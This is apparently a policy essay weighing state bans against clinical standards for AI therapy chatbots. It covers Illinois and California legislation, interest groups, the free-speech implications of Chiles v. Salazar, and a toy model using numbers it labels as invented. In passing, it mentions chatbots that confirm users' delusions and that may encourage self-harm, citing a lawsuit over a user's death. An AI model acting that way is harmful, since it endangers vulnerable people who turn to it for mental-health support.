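Slingshot AI complained that Illinois removed purpose-built products but left general-purpose assistants available, and the same objection applies to any similar ban. Supporters of bans can reply that few of the banned products have been tested in a randomised trial. They can also argue that the word "therapy" may lead people to trust a chatbot more than they should, while general-purpose assistants don't promise treatment.

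Strict standards can have the same effect as a ban. Woebot, one of the best-studied therapy chatbots, closed its consumer app in 2025 after serving about 1.5 million people. The Assembly committee's analysis attributes the closure to problems with FDA authorisation and to competition from models such as ChatGPT. If proving that a product works costs more than a company can earn, careful companies give up, and their users may turn to an assistant that nobody has shown to work. Slingshot's argument against bans therefore also applies to expensive standards.

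Human therapy fails many patients as well. In trials of psychotherapy for depression, only about four patients in ten see their symptoms fall by half. In a survey of more than 14,000 people who had received psychological treatment from health services in England and Wales, about one in 20 reported lasting bad effects. Demanding that an AI harm nobody would be unreasonable when therapists cannot meet that standard.

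However, researchers know much more about how often therapists help than about how often chatbots do. Patients may also have blamed therapy for a decline that their illness caused, a problem that applies equally to chatbots. A fair comparison would weigh the total benefits and harms of each treatment for similar patients, rather than compare the worst cases of one with the average results of the other.

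Opponents of bans also fear that researchers cannot gather more evidence on AI tools where their use is illegal. California's doctors and hospitals asked for explicit permission to research and develop AI tools for mental health. Other opponents objected to a proposed rule against training AI on psychotherapy data because they thought the rule could halt the development of better tools.

An exemption for research solves much of this problem, and companies can run trials in other states. The exemption doesn't help find rare harms, which may appear only among thousands of users. But we learn little from widespread use unless someone studies the results, as the case of ChatGPT shows.

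### Who supports a ban, and who would gain from it

The national associations of psychologists and psychiatrists have mostly asked for standards, while several state associations have worked for bans.

| Group | What it has asked for |
|---|---|
| American Psychological Association | Stronger evidence before release, monitoring afterwards and a public list of cleared products |
| American Psychiatric Association | Restrictions on high-risk tools for now, human oversight, standard labels and accountable developers |
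| California's associations of psychologists and of family therapists | SB 903, which they co-sponsored |
| National Association of Social Workers, Illinois chapter | The Illinois act |
| California Medical Association and California Hospital Association | Amendments to SB 903 to protect clinicians' use of AI |
| Mental Health America of California, an advocacy group | SB 903 |
| California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet | Freedom to use AI when a clinician makes the final decisions |
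| Slingshot AI | Room for low-risk wellness chatbots under existing rules |
| Nicholas Jacobson, a developer of Therabot | A route to market that does not depend on prescriptions alone |

Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the FDA's committee that regulated mental health chatbots were likely in the future, but that companies were mostly selling other products. Wright was most concerned about products marketed for one purpose and used for another. The proposed public list would also cover products that the FDA tolerates but has not authorised. In a letter to the Federal Trade Commission in late 2024, the association had argued that laws against unqualified people calling themselves psychologists should apply to chatbots too. The association's position is thus close to an advertising ban combined with clinical standards.

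Critics can easily suspect that therapists support bans to protect their incomes. Illinois's regulator listed protecting jobs among the benefits of the state's act. In California, Senator Padilla wrote that algorithms "are not fit to take over the jobs of human therapists". In May 2026, the state Senate's floor analysis listed 36 supporters of SB 903. Five were unions, and about 20 provided mental health or social services or represented organisations that did.

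But the list also includes the state's parent-teacher association, a privacy group and the Alliance for Children's Rights, none of which earns money from therapy. The opponents also had financial interests. TechNet represents companies that develop AI, Teladoc Health sells remote care, and hospitals could save on wages if software did more of the work. The California Medical Association, which represents psychiatrists among other doctors, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, so health professionals were on both sides. SB 903 would also have done little about free assistants, which are probably therapists' biggest AI competitors.

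Clinicians may sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and also benefit from restricting it. The Assembly committee cites a survey in which half of psychiatrists and over 70% of counsellors worried that AI would worsen mental health overall. Counsellors may be more worried because AI threatens their work more, or because they know more about talking treatments. Either way, the money at stake is a reason to check both sides' claims about patients, but it isn't evidence of which policy would help patients more.

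The doctors and hospitals argued that California's licensing laws already prohibit psychotherapy delivered by AI, so part of SB 903 was redundant. If they are right, other states' licensing laws may also prohibit it, even without a specific ban. Legislators who prefer clinical standards would then have to create an exception to those laws, since FDA authorisation alone might not make AI psychotherapy legal.

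### May a state restrict what a machine says?

A therapy chatbot only produces words, so a ban could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The most relevant precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Colorado had prohibited licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, while allowing them to offer acceptance and support. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who uses only talk therapy, challenged the law.

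The Court sided with Chiles 8–1 in March 2026. It held that Colorado's law, as applied to talk therapy, discriminated based on viewpoint, and it told the lower courts to judge the law more strictly. Under strict scrutiny, the usual test for such laws, a state must show that a restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.

Colorado argued that it was regulating treatment, which is conduct. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that a state can't turn speech into conduct by calling it a treatment. Illinois therefore could not defend its ban just by calling a chatbot's words therapy.

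Illinois has better arguments, however. Its ban doesn't favour one opinion over another, since it stops an AI therapist from advising someone either to leave a marriage or to stay in it. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote that a law based on content but neutral between viewpoints would raise "a different and more difficult question". The ban also resembles a licensing law, and the majority accepted that such laws have traditionally set the qualifications for a profession. But the majority also noted that the first state bill to license counsellors apparently dates only from 1976, which a company could use to argue that states have no long tradition of requiring a licence to talk about people's problems.

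A chatbot has no constitutional rights, so the company would have to argue that the replies are its own speech or that users have a right to receive them. The judge in the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death rejected a similar argument at an early stage. *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope* (Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin, 2026) describes how RealPage has since cited *Chiles* in a free speech challenge to a New York law on software that recommends rents. Elon Musk's xAI made a similar argument against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI, and Colorado then repealed the provisions. As of July 2026, neither case had established how far *Chiles* protects software.

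If a court applied strict scrutiny to a therapy ban, the state might struggle to show that the ban was narrowly tailored. The state would have to explain why it forbids an app with safeguards but allows ChatGPT to hold the same conversation. A company challenging the ban could also point to clinical standards as a less restrictive way to protect patients.

But *Chiles* could endanger some clinical standards even more than it endangers bans. A rule that a chatbot must question delusions, or must never encourage suicide, dictates which view it expresses. If courts count the replies as the company's speech, that looks like the kind of rule the Court distrusts most. A state could argue convincingly that preventing suicide is a compelling interest, but it would still have to defend each rule in detail. Requiring FDA permission before a program may talk to patients would raise a similar problem,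 because it would resemble requiring a licence to publish. Courts could avoid these results by treating the chatbot as a product that performs a function, as they do with other medical software.

Lawsuits by injured patients are less vulnerable to legal challenge. The majority distinguished Colorado's law from malpractice claims because a patient who sues must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury. It also left room for laws that prohibit fraud or require companies to disclose plain facts. A state can therefore be fairly confident that it may punish a company for falsely claiming that its chatbot is a licensed psychologist, and may require a notice that the chatbot is AI.

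Legal scholars disagree about how much power the ruling leaves states. Erwin Chemerinsky, writing on SCOTUSblog, questioned whether states can still regulate professional speech effectively. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, warned that the decision could impair states' ability to regulate medical care at all, according to Graves and colleagues. Kagan's opinion suggests that at least two members of the majority would not go that far.

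### Where the users go

Suppose a state bans a therapy chatbot. A share *s* of its users switch to general-purpose assistants, a share *c* go to clinicians, and the rest get nothing. Each option has a net benefit, meaning its average benefit minus its average harm, compared with getting nothing. The ban helps these users only if

*s* × assistant's net benefit + *c* × clinician's net benefit > banned chatbot's net benefit.

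The numbers below are invented and give net benefit as points of improvement on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. In the starting case, users gain an average of 1.5 points from the chatbot. After a ban, 60% of them switch to an assistant and gain 1 point, 10% reach a clinician and gain 3 points, and the rest gain nothing. The average falls to 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.9 points, so in this case the ban does harm.

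| Case | Chatbot | Assistant | *s* | Clinician | *c* | Average after ban | Effect of ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.5 | 1.0 | 60% | 3.0 | 10% | 0.9 | Harmful |
| More users reach clinicians | 1.5 | 1.0 | 60% | 3.0 | 40% | 1.8 | Helpful |
| Chatbot causes rare, serious harm | 0.5 | 1.0 | 60% | 3.0 | 10% | 0.9 | Helpful |
| Chatbot and assistant both cause it | 0.5 | 0.0 | 60% | 3.0 | 10% | 0.3 | Harmful |

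The last two rows assume that one user in 1,000 suffers a harm as bad as losing 1,000 points, an average loss of 1 point per user. The ban becomes worthwhile if only the therapy chatbot causes this harm, but it is harmful again if assistants cause it too, because most users have moved to something equally dangerous and less helpful.

With the starting benefits and *s* at 60%, the ban breaks even when (1.5 − 0.6) ÷ 3 = 30% of users reach clinicians. That share is hard to reach where therapists are scarce. If every therapist in a town is fully booked, a former chatbot user who gets an appointment takes it from someone else, and the town gains nothing overall. Only appointments that would otherwise have gone unused, or that new therapists provide, should count towards *c*.

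Researchers have measured some of these quantities, but not the ones that matter most:

| Quantity | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|
| Chatbot's benefit | A few products over several weeks, often against a waiting list |
| Assistant's benefit | ChatGPT in one small trial, which found it about as good as a therapy chatbot |
| Clinician's benefit | Many trials of human therapy, though rarely with the same kinds of patients |
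| Rare harm from chatbots or assistants | No reliable rate |
| *s* and *c* | Nothing |

Surveys of use cannot fill the last row. Wright cited one in which 48.7% of respondents with a mental health condition had used a language model for psychological support in the past year. Assistants are therefore an obvious alternative to a therapy app, but the survey didn't measure how many people would switch to one after losing their app. Researchers could find out by following users of an app that is about to leave a state. Woebot's closure would have been a good opportunity.

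A small extension of the model allows a comparison between a ban and clinical standards. Suppose that under standards, a share *p* of users keep an approved chatbot worth *t* points, while the others do whatever they would do after a ban and average 0.9 points. The overall average is *p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × 0.9. This exceeds the ban's average of 0.9 whenever *t* is above 0.9, even if *p* is small. For example, if 30% of users keep a chatbot worth 1.5 points, the average is 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 1.08.

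Clinical standards protect people better than a ban if the approved chatbot is better for its users than whatever they would have used instead, so regulators should test for that. Without it, some users would turn to ChatGPT, some would see a clinician, and some would get no help. A chatbot that is better than a waiting list might not be better than that mixture, in which case approving it would do no good.

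The calculation assumes that the approved chatbot doesn't draw patients away from therapists. With these numbers, each patient who switches loses 1.5 points. If insurers used the chatbot's approval as a reason to stop paying for human therapy, standards could easily leave patients worse off than a ban would, so the fear of second-class care matters even if the chatbot works.

### Bans for some people, standards for others

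These quantities probably differ between groups of patients, which is a reason to consider mixed policies. The argument for waiting is strongest for minors, because hardly anyone has tested generative therapy chatbots on them. But banning only the therapy apps would not stop a 15-year-old from using ChatGPT.

A broader California bill in 2025 would have barred companies from offering chatbots to minors unless they could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations, according to AP's *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots*. No developer can guarantee that for every conversation, so Governor Newsom's fear of a total ban had some basis. He wrote in his veto message that the state could not prepare young people for AI "by preventing their use of these tools altogether", as PYMNTS (2025) reports. A workable compromise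 might bar unsupervised therapy chatbots for minors, allow closely supervised trials, and set safety rules for the assistants that teenagers already use.

A ban limited to people with severe illness also makes some sense. A chatbot that confirms delusions can do more harm to someone with psychosis than to someone with mild anxiety, and the person with psychosis has more to gain from a clinician. But a company has to identify these people before it can exclude them. Someone in the early stages of mania may feel wonderful and report no illness, so an initial questionnaire isn't enough, and the software must keep checking for signs of danger.

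This kind of exclusion conflicts with laws that restrict screening by AI. Illinois forbids clinicians to let AI detect mental states, and SB 903 would have required a professional to approve AI's screening decisions. In his veto message, Newsom objected to the breadth of the bill's restrictions, including the required approval for routine screening, according to Nonalgorithmic. A sensible rule might let software stop a session and alert a human by itself, but require a clinician's approval before it tells someone that they don't need help. False alarms would take some staff time, but a clinician would have a chance to catch the more dangerous mistake of telling someone who needs help that they don't.

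States could also allow AI therapy only under supervision. According to Senator Padilla's office, his principle was that AI can be a tool for licensed professionals but "cannot be the professional itself". Despite the veto, part of that principle became law in AB 1979, which bars AI from independently performing functions reserved for licensed professionals. The law also requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment.

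Supervision works only if clinicians can overrule the software. Newsom vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected them from retaliation for doing so. He objected that the bill would have the state's Labor Commissioner decide questions of clinical practice. That is a reasonable concern, but a therapist whose employer has bought an AI system may still hesitate to reject its advice regularly. A state that relies on supervision needs a body with clinical expertise that therapists can complain to.

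Legislators could also pass a temporary ban that would expire after three years unless they renewed it. It could exempt any product that had outperformed a general-purpose assistant in an independent trial. Companies would know what they had to prove, and patients would not have to rely on companies' untested claims in the meantime. The danger is that nobody would pay for the trials, so the state might have to fund them.

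Legislators can combine any of these policies with safety requirements for general-purpose assistants. In the starting case, raising an assistant's net benefit from 1.0 to 1.5 points would add 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 points to the average after a ban. It would also help the much larger number of people who talk to assistants about their problems but have never opened a therapy app.
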